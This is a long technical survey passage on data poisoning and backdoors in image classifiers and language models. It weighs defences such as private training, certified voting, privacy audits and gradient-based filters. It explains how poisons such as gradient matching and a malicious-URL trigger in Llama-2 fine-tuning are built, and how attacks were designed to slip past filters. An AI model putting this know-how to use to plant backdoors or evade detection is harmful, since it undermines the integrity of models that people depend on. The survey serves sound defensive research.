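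The simple formula becomes uninformative well before 250 documents. At these values of ε and δ, the additive term alone exceeds 1 once 13 sequences are changed, which is about five average poisoned documents. Keeping the factor at ten for 250 changed sequences would require an ε of about 0.009. Private training already lowers accuracy substantially at ε = 2. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size.

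#### An empty guarantee is not a successful attack

When the limit is above 100%, the attack may or may not work. In the Llama sentiment experiment with 67 poisoned records and ε = 8, the factor was e^536, yet DP-SGD stopped nearly all the attacks. DP-SGD did stop protecting the model when there was more poison, but only at amounts far larger than the amount at which the limit passed 100%.

For VaultGemma, a rough comparison of poison with noise is more informative than the formula. Training took 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences. If it drew on all 13 trillion tokens of the dataset, each sequence entered about four batches and could contribute at most about 4C. The noise multiplier was 0.614, so the accumulated noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of about 194C, far more than one poisoned sequence could contribute. But 660 sequences that all pushed in the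 same direction could contribute about 2,700C, or 14 times that standard deviation.

The noise therefore wouldn't hide 250 well-aligned documents, although clipping might still keep them from implanting the backdoor. Souly and colleagues used ordinary training, so repeating their experiment with DP-SGD would show how many documents an attacker needs against a private model.

### Certified predictions from a vote of models

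The group privacy formula limits the probability of an outcome over many possible training runs, whereas a user wants to know whether a particular prediction is safe. A developer can get such a guarantee by training many models and letting them vote:

1. Train many models on the same data with DP-SGD, using new random batches and new noise each time.
2. For each test input, count how many models choose each class, and predict the most common one.
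3. From the counts, calculate a statistical lower limit p₁ on the probability that a newly trained model would choose the winning class, and an upper limit p₂ for the runner-up.
4. Use the privacy analysis to calculate how far k changed training examples could lower the first probability and raise the second.
5. Find the largest k for which the winning class still stays ahead.

The vote provably stays the same for up to this number of changes. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the vote is correct and provably stays the same under a stated number of changes.

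The certificate is useful even if the training data already contain poison. Privacy guarantees cover removing examples as well as adding them, so if no 20 changes to the data can alter a vote, removing 20 poisoned examples can't alter it either. The models trained on the poisoned data therefore give the same answer that models trained on the clean data would have.

If δ = 0, there are two classes, and 99% of models agree, the attacker has to raise the other class from 1% to 50%, a factor of 50. Since ln 50 is about 3.9, changing three training examples at ε = 1, or 39 at ε = 0.1, can't change the outcome of the vote.

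#### A tighter calculation for DP-SGD

A single pair of ε and δ describes DP-SGD incompletely. The same training run satisfies the definition for many pairs, with a larger δ at a smaller ε. The privacy profile is the curve δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole curve to certify a vote. If δ(ε) is the profile for k changes, the vote is safe whenever

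max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first part is the lowest probability the winning class could have after k changes. The second is the lowest probability that a model does not choose the runner-up after those changes. If the two add up to more than 1, the winning class is still more likely than the runner-up. Each maximum can use a different point on the curve, so each part uses the pair of ε and δ that gives the tightest bound for the vote.

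The method treats added and removed examples separately, so k changes give k + 1 cases. Two changes, for example, could be two additions, two removals or one of each. The vote has to pass the test in every case.

#### An error in earlier group accounting

The paper also corrects a certificate for DP-SGD that Liu, Cullen and colleagues published in 2023. Their proof relied on a theorem for a quantity that changes by at most one unit when r examples change. In DP-SGD, each example can contribute a clipped gradient of length up to C, so r examples can change the sum by up to rC. With 50 poisoned examples, their calculation therefore understated the largest possible change in a batch's gradient sum by a factor of 50.

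The simplest correction divides the noise multiplier by r, but this makes the certificate very pessimistic because it treats every batch that contains any of the r poisoned examples as if it contained all of them. With 50 poisoned examples among 50,000 and batches of 128, about 12% of batches contain at least one poisoned example, but fewer than 1% contain two or more. The new method uses the actual distribution of the number of poisoned examples in a batch.

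#### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The experiments started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Private training used C = 1, σ = 3 and batches of 128, and the main results are for eight epochs. On both datasets, the new calculation certified higher accuracy than earlier DP-SGD accounting did.

The paper notes that, at settings like these, each step behaves almost as if it used Gaussian noise without random sampling, which allows a rough estimate of what the method can certify. Over eight epochs on CIFAR-10, one changed example can contribute about 8C in total. The noise accumulated over the 3,125 steps has a standard deviation of 168C, so each change shifts the result by at most 0.048 standard deviations. If 99% of models agree, the winning class has a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, enough to withstand about 48 changes. The table gives this estimate for other cases, assuming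 all the remaining models choose the same other class.

| Share of models that agree | Changes certified after 8 epochs | After 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26 | 19 |
| 99% | 48 | 35 |
| 99.9% | 64 | 47 |

Longer training weakens the certificate because the poison's contribution grows in proportion to the number of epochs, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. These settings give very strong privacy, with ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for one changed example after eight epochs. Applying group privacy to that single (ε, δ) pair would certify only about 25 changes at 99% agreement, about half as many as the full privacy profile certifies.

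#### Comparison with splitting the data

The main alternative in the experiments is Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training data into N separate parts, trains one model on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. It needs neither clipping nor noise. An added or removed example affects only one part, so k changes can alter at most k votes. If 70 of 100 models vote for the winning class and 20 vote for the runner-up, each altered vote can narrow the gap of 50 by at most two, so the prediction stays the same after any 24 changes.

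With 100 parts, the number used for CIFAR-10, this method can certify at most 49 changes, even when all the models agree. The MNIST experiments also used 150 and 200 parts, which raise the maximum to 74 and 99. But more parts leave less data for each model. With 100 parts, each CIFAR-10 model has 500 images, and with 200 parts, each MNIST model has 300.

DP-SGD lets every model learn from the whole dataset but adds noise to its training. It has no fixed maximum number of changes to the dataset that it can tolerate, but the number of trained models limits what the developer can prove. If 100 models all agree on a prediction, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that at least 93.3% of models trained this way would agree, which is enough to tolerate about 31 changes on CIFAR-10. Full agreement among 1,000 models raises this to about 51 changes, and among 10,000 to about 67. Each model needs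 its own private training run, which here uses 50 randomly altered versions of every image to improve accuracy. The developer can run these in parallel, but repeating them thousands of times for a large language model is infeasible.

The certificate applies only to the models' vote, so a developer who deploys one model has just a limit on the probability that it gives the wrong answer.

#### Triggers in the test input

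A certificate for a clean photograph doesn't cover the same photograph with a trigger on it, and the defender can't certify the version with the trigger without knowing what the trigger looks like. The method therefore also adds Gaussian noise to each test image and combines the privacy profiles of training and prediction. The combined certificate covers up to k changed training examples and any change to the test image up to a certain length. This approach also works for Deep Partition Aggregation when the defender adds the same noise to the test images.

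So far, this covers only faint triggers. One set of MNIST experiments allowed a change of length 0.2 in the test image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, and the four-pixel mark that Du and colleagues used could have length 2.

### Bounding the parameters themselves

Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues certify models trained without differential privacy in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). Their method tracks ordinary training with SGD or Adam and calculates a region that contains every set of parameters the attacker could have produced. The attacker may change a limited number of examples and labels in any way, and may adapt the changes as training proceeds. If every model in the final region gives the same prediction for an input, no permitted attack can change that prediction. The region also gives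 limits on other harm, such as a loss of overall accuracy.

This certificate applies to a given model and training algorithm, so it needs no vote and no added noise. But the region tends to grow during training. After the first step, the poison may have moved a parameter to any value between, say, 0.9 and 1.1. The gradients of the clean examples depend on that parameter, so they are uncertain too, and the next step has to allow for both uncertainties. In DP-SGD, noise that the attacker can't predict hides small differences in the parameters, so the proof doesn't have to track them through training.

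### Using poison to measure privacy

Jagielski and colleagues used the connection between privacy and poisoning in reverse, to test privacy with poisoning attacks. If k poisoned examples change the probability of some outcome by more than a factor of e^(kε), the algorithm can't be ε-differentially private. An attack can therefore establish a lower bound on ε, whereas the usual analysis establishes an upper bound.

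In such an audit, the researchers train many models with the poison and many without it, then count how often each group passes a test for the poison's influence. If p₀ is the larger of the two probabilities of passing and p₁ the smaller, ε must be at least ln(p₀/p₁)/k. To allow for chance, they replace p₀ with a lower confidence limit and p₁ with an upper one. The number of models limits how high this bound on ε can be. With 500 models in each group and one poisoned example, a perfect test proves only that ε is at least 4.54, with 99% confidence.

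Because clipping weakens ordinary backdoors, Jagielski and colleagues looked for a direction in which the model varies little between training runs. A small push in that direction stands out from the normal variation, so the poison doesn't need a large gradient. Their audit raised the lower limit on ε about tenfold over earlier methods, to within a factor of about ten of the proven upper limit.

This limits how much better DP-SGD could be than its formal guarantee. Even if VaultGemma's true ε were 0.2 instead of 2, the factor for 250 changed sequences would still be e^50. An audit also can't certify safety, since a stronger attack might reveal a larger ε.

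#### Audits with a single training run

*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces how later researchers made audits tighter and reduced the computation they require. Many audits now need only one training run. The auditor creates hundreds of unusual examples, called canaries, and adds a random selection of them to the training data. After training, the auditor uses the model's loss on each canary to guess whether it was included. Frequent correct guesses show that single examples have a measurable influence on the model.

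Single-run audits of DP-SGD usually find much less influence than the guarantee allows. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited an image network trained on CIFAR-10 with ε from 1 to 10. At ε = 1, the measured lower bounds were close to zero for every type of canary. At ε = 10, specially designed canaries gave clearly higher values than random or mislabelled images, but the results varied widely between runs. An audit that uses only mislabelled images, which resemble the poison in a label-flipping attack, can therefore underestimate the influence of a carefully designed example.

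The measured ε may also be low because the canaries were removed. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) used 500 randomly mislabelled CIFAR-10 images as canaries, and the measured ε fell substantially when a defence filtered out about 75% of them. The filter would presumably help against crude label flipping too, but the result is little evidence about poison that passes the filter.

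Clipping with very little noise leaves the influence of single examples detectable in language models. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B with C = 1 and σ = 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, and included each canary only once. Training ran for 2,700 steps so that the model predicted new text as well as one trained without privacy. Synthetic canaries were the only type for which the audit could identify more than 75% of the included canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of those left out. At this noise level, one clipped gradient can shift the sum by 256 standard deviations in a single step, so the noise hides almost nothing and any protection against poisoning has to come from clipping.

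## Poisoned examples whose gradients look ordinary

Clipping shrinks a poisoned example's gradient only if it is longer than the clipping norm. Hong and colleagues expected poison gradients to be unusually long in every attack they listed, but another attack from the same year doesn't depend on long gradients because it uses many correctly labelled images whose gradients each push the model slightly in the direction the attacker wants.

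### Gradient matching

The simplest way to make a network misclassify a chosen picture, the target, is to add it to the training data with the wrong label. Someone checking the data could notice the label, so *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) imitates the effect with clean-label poison, meaning altered images that keep their correct labels. The attacker slightly alters images from the class that the network should assign to the target, so that their average gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target.

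Direction is enough because of how a gradient step changes the loss. Let t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, g the gradient of a whole batch, and γ the angle between them. For a small step with learning rate η,

change in the target's loss ≈ −η · ‖g‖ · ‖t‖ · cos γ

The network moves towards the attacker's label whenever cos γ is positive, however short the gradients are. Their lengths affect only how large a step can be before the approximation fails. Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss is certain to fall if

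η < cos γ · ‖t‖ / (L · ‖g‖)

where L limits how quickly t can change as the parameters move. (The proposition as printed has the two lengths the other way up, but its proof leads to this form.) If the cosine stays above some fixed positive value from a certain step onwards, t shrinks to zero, and training settles where it no longer changes the loss on the attacker's label.

The proof doesn't show that the alignment will last. The attacker aligns the gradients for one trained network, and the victim's network starts from different random parameters. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the cosine between t and the batch gradients during the victim's training. Early in training, the cosine was positive with and without poison. Later it stayed positive in the poisoned network but became negative in the clean one.

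#### How alignment replaces size

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of 50,000 training images. Each poison gradient has length 0.05, like that of a clean image the network classifies confidently, and its cosine with t is only 0.1. A poisoned image therefore contributes 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.005 in the direction of t each time it enters a batch. Over 40 epochs, the 500 images contribute 100 in total. A single mislabelled copy of the target with a gradient of length 1.4 would contribute 56 over the same period.

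Clipping at C = 0.1 cuts the mislabelled copy's contribution from 56 to 4 but leaves the 500 images' contribution at 100. Lowering C below 0.05 shrinks the poison gradients too, but it shrinks the clean ones by the same factor.

A comparison by Geiping and colleagues supports the idea that an attack doesn't need to match the length of the target's gradient. The attack succeeded 91% of the time when they matched only the gradient's direction, and 61% when they tried to match its length as well. Matching both worked better only in very narrow networks.

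The poison gradients in this attack differ in orientation from clean ones, since they tilt the batch gradient towards t. But a defender can't measure that tilt without knowing the target and the attacker's label.

#### Results without a defence

On a standard benchmark with 100 targets from CIFAR-10, the attacker could change 1% of the training images, shifting each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Gradient matching succeeded for 45% of the targets when the victim trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, from scratch. The dog-and-fish attack of Shafahi and colleagues succeeded for none. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time when 0.05% of the images were poisoned. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, gradient matching changed overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

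Geiping and colleagues also tried to remove the poison with a filter for outliers in the network's internal representations. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 images, all in one class of 5,000. Of the 500 images the filter removed from that class, 248 were poisoned, whereas 200 would be expected if the 500 were chosen at random.

### The tests with private training

*Witches' Brew* describes strong differential privacy as the only existing defence that partly limits the attack. In its CIFAR-10 test, the noise needed to bring attack success below 15% lowered validation accuracy by over 20%. An attacker who knows the noise level can allow for it when preparing the poison, which weakens the defence further.

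However, Geiping and colleagues didn't test standard DP-SGD. To keep the computation manageable, they clipped each batch's gradient to length 1 instead of clipping each example's, and they varied only the noise. Clipping a batch's gradient doesn't reduce the poison's share of the update. They focused on noise because, in their reading, Hong and colleagues had identified it as the main source of protection. That reading fits Hong and colleagues' tests with several poisoned examples, but in the tests with only one, clipping alone stopped most of the attacks.

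Yang and colleagues later tested DP-SGD against the 100 benchmark attacks. With 200 epochs of training, it reduced attack success from 45% to 2%, but also reduced accuracy from 94.95% to 80.71%. With 40 epochs, attack success fell from 25% to 2% and accuracy from 92.48% to 70.34%. This experiment may not have clipped individual gradients either. The 200-epoch run took 83 minutes, only 6% longer than ordinary training, whereas even efficient per-example clipping usually adds at least 25% to training time.

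Per-example clipping should do little against gradient matching if the poison gradients have ordinary lengths, which is the main assumption of the calculation above. That assumption is untested, because Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment of whole batches, not the lengths of individual poison gradients.

The defence in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) kept much more accuracy. It creates poisons during training and adds them to the batches, so that the network learns to resist them. In Yang and colleagues' comparison over 40 epochs, one version reduced attack success to 1% with an accuracy of 90.67%. It took two hours, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary training.

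### Dropping isolated examples

Yang and colleagues argue that gradient matching avoids the usual warning signs but leaves a different one. An attacker limited to slight changes in each image can't make every image's gradient closely match the target's. The researchers tested different combinations of the 500 poisons to find the smallest set that still made the attack succeed. This set contained about 8% of the poisons, or 40 images, when the victim trained the network from scratch, but about 90% when the victim retrained only the last layer. They explain that the last layer has far fewer parameters, so its gradient is easier to match.

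In the calculation above, 40 poisons with gradients of length 0.05 could contribute at most 80 over 40 epochs, which would require perfect alignment. That is more than the mislabelled copy's 56, but each poison has to match the target's gradient much more closely, which makes its own gradient less typical of its class.

Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of these effective poisons moved closer to the target's during training but stayed very different from one another. Both are possible when gradients have many dimensions. Suppose 40 gradients of equal length each have a cosine of 0.3 with t, and the rest of each one points in an unrelated direction. Any two of them then have a cosine of only 0.3² = 0.09, but the unrelated parts mostly cancel in their average, which has a cosine of 0.89 with t. Together, the poisons therefore imitate the target well, even though each one imitates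 it poorly and resembles neither its class nor the other poisons.

#### How the method works

The method, called EPIC, looks for examples whose gradients have no close neighbours in their own class:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs, because the effective poisons become isolated only after some training.
2. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which is a cheap substitute for the full gradient.
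3. In each class, choose a fixed share of the examples, between 10% and 30%, as medoids. These are representative examples, chosen so that the distances from all the examples to their nearest medoid add up to as little as possible.
4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid.
5. Permanently drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
6. Train on the remaining data for a few epochs, then repeat from step 2.

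Finding the best set of medoids is computationally hard, so the algorithm adds them one at a time, choosing the example that most reduces the total distance.

For example, suppose the gradients of five examples are the single numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 5. With two medoids, the algorithm chooses 0.2 and then 5. The four smallest gradients form one group, and the algorithm drops the example at 5 because it is alone in its group. With three medoids, the algorithm also chooses 0.5, which is now alone too, so it also drops that example, though it was only slightly unusual. Choosing more medoids removes more poison but also more clean data.

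| Attack | Training | Attack success before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45% → 1% | 94.95% → 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 78.54% → 11.55% | 94.42% → 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.69% → 94.80% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40% → 0% | 94.68% → 94.81% |

Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that also aligns gradients, and Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target's internal representation with those of poisoned images. When the network was trained from scratch, EPIC lowered accuracy by five to six points, much less than the 14 points DP-SGD lost when defending against gradient matching. With the smallest share of medoids, EPIC kept accuracy at 92.50% and still reduced gradient matching's success rate to 2.3%.

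Yang and colleagues also prove that training on the remaining examples lowers the training loss almost as well as training on all of them, provided that the dropped examples contribute little to the overall gradient. This guarantees the quality of the model but doesn't show that the method will find the poison. An attacker who knows about the defence could try to give the effective poisons similar gradients, so that they form a group and the algorithm keeps them. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation and to weaken the attack, but they leave part of the question to future work.

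The results support a weaker form of the original idea. In these attacks, the effective poison gradients were unusual in their position relative to other gradients, but not necessarily in their length. Clipping doesn't use relative position, because it scales each gradient separately. The filtering method also drops isolated clean examples, which may include the rare but valid ones that DP-SGD learns badly.

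### Backdoors that the network learns early

The gradients of backdoor examples can also look ordinary if the defender measures them after the network has learned the trigger. Networks often learn triggers quickly, and the poisoned examples then have small losses and short gradients, as happened with the white squares in the FashionMNIST study.

In logistic regression, for instance, a poisoned example's loss falls from 3.0 to 0.01 as the model's probability for the attacker's label rises from 5% to 99%. If the input has length 1, the gradient's length falls from 0.95 to 0.01, and at some point it matches the length of a typical clean example's gradient.

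*BackdoorBench* measured a similarity among poison gradients, which all push the same parameters in the same direction. This similarity makes their average long early in training and also makes their loss fall quickly to a low value.

#### Using low loss to find backdoors

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* uses the rapid fall in loss as a warning sign. Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss early in training, and a strong attack may need only 50 or 100 of them. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples also reach a low loss. The method therefore widens the gap first:

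1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, reverse the gradient step for any example whose loss falls below 0.5, which means the network gives its label a probability above 61%. This keeps the loss on clean examples from falling far, while the loss on backdoor examples drops so quickly that it tends to get past the limit.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining epochs, train normally on the other 99% and reverse the gradient steps for the examples set aside, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

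Setting aside 1% of the training data is often enough even if the attacker has poisoned 10%, because the poisoned examples all train the network to make the same link. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%, though a network trained on clean data reached 89.12%. The most resistant attack still succeeded 29.81% of the time. With half the training data poisoned, the method reduced the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%.

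In a separate comparison of ways to remove a backdoor, adding noise to gradients was much less effective than reversing them. With 20% of the examples set aside, a simple patch attack still succeeded 47.65% of the time when noise was used, compared with 3.04% for the full method.

Du and colleagues looked for backdoors among the examples with the highest loss, while *Anti-Backdoor Learning* looks among those with the lowest. The two approaches are consistent because private training kept Du and colleagues' network from learning the trigger, whereas *Anti-Backdoor Learning* lets the network learn it first. If clipping only delays the learning, the poisoned examples could have normal losses when the defender checks, and a search at either end of the ranking would miss them.

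### Detectors that follow gradients over time

A detector that follows each example throughout training doesn't have to choose a single moment to inspect. *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) tracks how individual training examples affect the parameter updates and flags those with a suspicious influence. The method is specifically for clean-label backdoors.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonSpot against a new clean-label backdoor attack that had poisoned 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. PoisonSpot compared the gradients of suspected images over time with those of a clean reference set containing 5% of the data. It found one of the 20 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 73.84% of the clean ones.

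Flagging the same proportion of images at random would have caught about 15 of the 20. The poisoned images must therefore have received less suspicious scores than most clean images did. Clean images varied so much in their influence on training that their scores filled most of the range, so the few poisoned ones did not stand out. This is a single test by the attack's designers, who could not repeat it on larger images because the detector needed more than 100 GB of memory even for CIFAR-10. But the result contradicts the idea that following gradients for long enough will always expose the poison.

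*Anti-Backdoor Learning* failed against the same attack. The attack still succeeded 97.63% of the time, and the method lowered accuracy from 94.24% to 91.37%. Losses on the poisoned images were similar to or higher than those on clean images, so the method set aside clean images instead. At its usual setting it would set aside 500 images, at least 480 of them clean, because there were only 20 poisons. The poisoned images had correct labels, which probably explains part of the difference from the earlier backdoors. The network can learn such an image from its normal content, so the loss on it need not fall unusually fast.

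None of the seven defences in the paper's main evaluation clips the gradients of individual examples, so these results don't show how well DP-SGD would work. With only 20 poisoned images, limiting each example's influence might help, as it did against the 67 poisoned records in the Llama sentiment experiment. But if the poison gradients are no larger than clean ones, any benefit would have to come from the noise.

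*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* presents another detector based on how examples behave during training. It criticises earlier methods for relying on clean reference data and for being sensitive to the amount of poison and the type of trigger. The failure with 20 images illustrates the sensitivity to the amount of poison. A detector that looks for groups or extremes has little signal when the poison makes up 0.04% of the data.

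#### Starting from known poison

A defender who has already found a few poisoned examples can look for others like them. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) does this without using the gradients of the model under attack. It trains a separate network on other images to judge similarity, then compares each training image with a small set of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, this found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test of an attack without a trigger, including gradient matching, and left an attack success rate of at most 5%.

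In these tests, the method discarded less than 2% of the training data, or fewer than 1,000 images, about half of which were poisoned. Han and colleagues say that filters that don't use verified examples, including filters based on gradients, tend to discard much more clean data.

The changes to the images can therefore leave a detectable trace even when outlier filters find almost nothing. The first verified poisons are hard to get, however. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that altered an image but kept its correct label.

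### Poisoned data that reproduces gradient attacks

The attacks described so far affect a chosen target or inputs with a trigger. An indiscriminate attack has to damage the whole model, which is harder to do with a small amount of ordinary-looking poison. In distributed training, where participants compute gradients themselves, a malicious participant can send any list of numbers as a gradient, and even one such participant can ruin a model trained by plain averaging. A data poisoner can send only examples, which limits the gradients they can produce. A small colour image has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than most networks have parameters, so many possible gradients don't correspond to any image.

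Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, computed a harmful gradient and searched for images that would produce a similar one. They found that images can match it closely enough to disrupt training. When they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, poisoning 1% of the data made three of four training runs diverge. Accuracy can then fall to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

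Bouaziz and colleagues assume an attacker with much more power than an ordinary data poisoner. This attacker sees the network's current parameters and adds new poison at every training step, whereas someone who poisons a public dataset has to prepare all the examples in advance. They call this threat model impractical for now and present it as a worst case. The attack also became weaker when they required the poison to stay close to real images.

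The optimiser made a large difference. With Adam, 1% poison lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20% poison, the best accuracy fell to 62.1% and came at epoch 22 instead of epoch 4. Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam normalises the combined gradient, so training can't diverge as abruptly.

They also tested MultiKrum, a defence that averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours. With 5% poison, the attack still greatly reduced accuracy, even though MultiKrum was set to tolerate 10%. On average, 91% of the poison gradients passed the filter. Only 0.02% passed in a cruder attack that pushed directly against the clean gradients.

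The main experiments used neither gradient clipping nor DP-SGD, and clipping would probably affect the two results differently. Under plain averaging, the attacker could produce very long gradients without penalty, and the sudden divergence suggests that they were long. Per-example clipping would cap the length of each gradient, so poisoned examples making up 1% of the batch could contribute only about 1% of the maximum total length. Against MultiKrum, the poison gradients had to stay close to the clean ones, so clipping would shorten both by similar amounts and leave the attacker with much of its influence.

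## Using gradient structure to filter fine-tuning data

Clipping depends only on a gradient's length, so it does little against poisoned examples whose gradients are as long as those of clean examples. But gradients of the same length can differ in their internal pattern, which a filter can use to find poisoned examples and delete them before training. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a filter for language model fine-tuning data.

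### Spectral entropy

The filter uses the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the internal representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is a matrix with one row per token and one column per entry of the representation. Like any matrix, it is a sum of patterns at right angles to one another, each a column vector multiplied by a row vector. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns. If one singular value is far larger than the rest, almost the whole gradient follows a single pattern.

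Spectral entropy measures how evenly the strength is spread over the patterns. The method works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, compute the output layer's gradient for each training example separately.
2. Keep only the first eighth of the rows and of the columns, to save time.
3. Compute the 16 largest singular values of what remains.
4. Divide each singular value by their sum, which gives 16 shares p₁ to p₁₆.
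5. Compute the entropy −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) and divide it by ln 16, so that the score lies between 0 and 1.
6. Draw a smooth curve of how common each score is. Find the peaks nearest 0 and 1, set the threshold at the lowest point between them, and delete every example above it. If the curve has no two clear peaks, use a threshold of 0.7.

In a simplified example with four singular values instead of 16, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.030 + 3 · 0.046 = 0.168. Dividing by ln 4 ≈ 1.386 gives a score of 0.12. Four equal shares have an entropy of ln 4, so their score is 1.

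Rescaling a gradient multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so their shares don't change. Clipping only rescales a gradient, so it doesn't change the score.

### Why poison might score higher

Zhao and colleagues expect clean examples to reinforce what the model learned in pretraining, so the gradients from these examples should follow a few dominant patterns. A poisoned example has to preserve normal behaviour on the task and also connect the trigger with the attacker's output. They argue that doing both spreads the gradient over more patterns.

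The length of the answer may be a simpler explanation. For a text, the output layer's gradient has the same form as a classifier's, prediction minus label multiplied by the internal representation, but with one term per predicted token:

gradient = (p₁ − y₁) · h₁ + … + (p_T − y_T) · h_T

Each term is a column times a row, so T tokens produce at most T nonzero singular values. The score therefore can't exceed ln T / ln 16, which is 0.5 for four tokens and 0.75 for eight.

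In the tests, the attacker adds ", and click <malicious_url> for more information" to the answer, making it roughly a dozen tokens longer. Correct answers to factual questions are often just a few tokens long. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a clean answer of up to eight tokens can't score above 0.75. On FreebaseQA, one of the datasets, the best thresholds for separating poisoned from clean data were between 0.755 and 0.758. The filter may therefore mainly detect that the poisoned answers are longer. Comparing poisoned examples with clean ones of the same length would test this.

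If the answer is a single token, as in many classification tasks, every gradient has only one nonzero singular value, so every example scores 0 and the method can't separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

### Results on question answering

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. They tested four attacks. One used a rare string such as "cf" as the trigger, another used a fixed sentence about a film, and a third placed different words in different parts of the prompt. The fourth rewrote the prompt in the style of the Bible.

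In the table, recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter deleted. F1 combines recall with the number of false alarms, and the last column can be calculated from recall and F1. The ranges cover the results for the four attacks.

| Dataset | Attack success before | After | Recall | F1 | Clean examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 49.8–99.0% | 0% | 100% | 69.7–73.4% | 246–295 of 3,061 |
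| FreebaseQA | 94.0–99.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 1–2 of 4,500 |
| CoQA | 95.0–99.0% | 0% | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 3–4 of 4,500 |
| NQ | 95.9–99.1% | 0% | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | 24–27 of 4,500 |

With the rare-string trigger on WebQA, the filter deleted all 340 poisoned examples, along with 271 clean ones, about 9% of the clean training data. Almost half of the deleted examples were clean. The F1 score is twice the number of poisoned examples found, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. Here it is 680 / (680 + 271), or 71.5%.

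Losing these examples had little effect on overall accuracy, which fell by at most 1.7 percentage points on any dataset and sometimes rose. But the deleted examples are not a random sample. If the score mostly reflects length, filtering removes many of the longer answers from the training data, and overall accuracy could hide the harm, as it did for the rare digits in private training.

The filter also removed 10.6% of WebQA and less than 0.6% of each of the other datasets when they were unpoisoned.

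#### Comparison with clustering

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier filter that starts from the same output-layer gradients. The filter converts them into frequencies, much as image compression does, sorts the examples into two clusters and deletes the smaller one. It therefore assumes that some examples, but fewer than half, are poisoned. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on the unpoisoned WebQA data, it deleted almost half the examples.

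On the poisoned WebQA data, the clustering filter missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned examples, and the attacks still failed completely after fine-tuning. A filter can therefore stop a backdoor without finding every poisoned example, if too few remain for the model to learn it.

Spectral entropy doesn't depend on poison being rare. Its recall was 100% at every share of poison from 1% to 90%. Its average F1 was 82.4% when poison made up at most 5% of the data and 98.8% when it made up more than half, partly because false alarms lower precision more when there are few poisoned examples. With 1% poison in WebQA, wrongly deleting 9% of the clean examples would mean about 300 false alarms for 34 poisoned examples, and an F1 of 18%.

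#### Attacks designed to avoid the filter

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the filter works. The attacker added ordinary sentences before each question that asked for careful consideration and a detailed answer, and kept the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious phrase. Recall was still 100% on all four datasets, and attack success, which ranged from 66% to 99.95% without the filter, fell to 0%. On WebQA, F1 was about 72%, which means the filter again deleted about 260 clean examples.

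This is a fairly easy test for the filter. In the attack as Wu and colleagues describe it, the malicious phrase follows the complete correct answer, so keeping only part of the answer shortens the harmless text. The malicious phrase was the same in every test. If its length produces the high score, an attacker could try a shorter one, such as a single wrong name in place of the right one.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search directly for poisoned texts with low spectral entropy that still implant the backdoor. They expect this to be difficult because text consists of discrete words and the search would have to account for how each change affects the singular values. They claim robustness only against the attacks they tested.

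### Gradient directions in image classifiers

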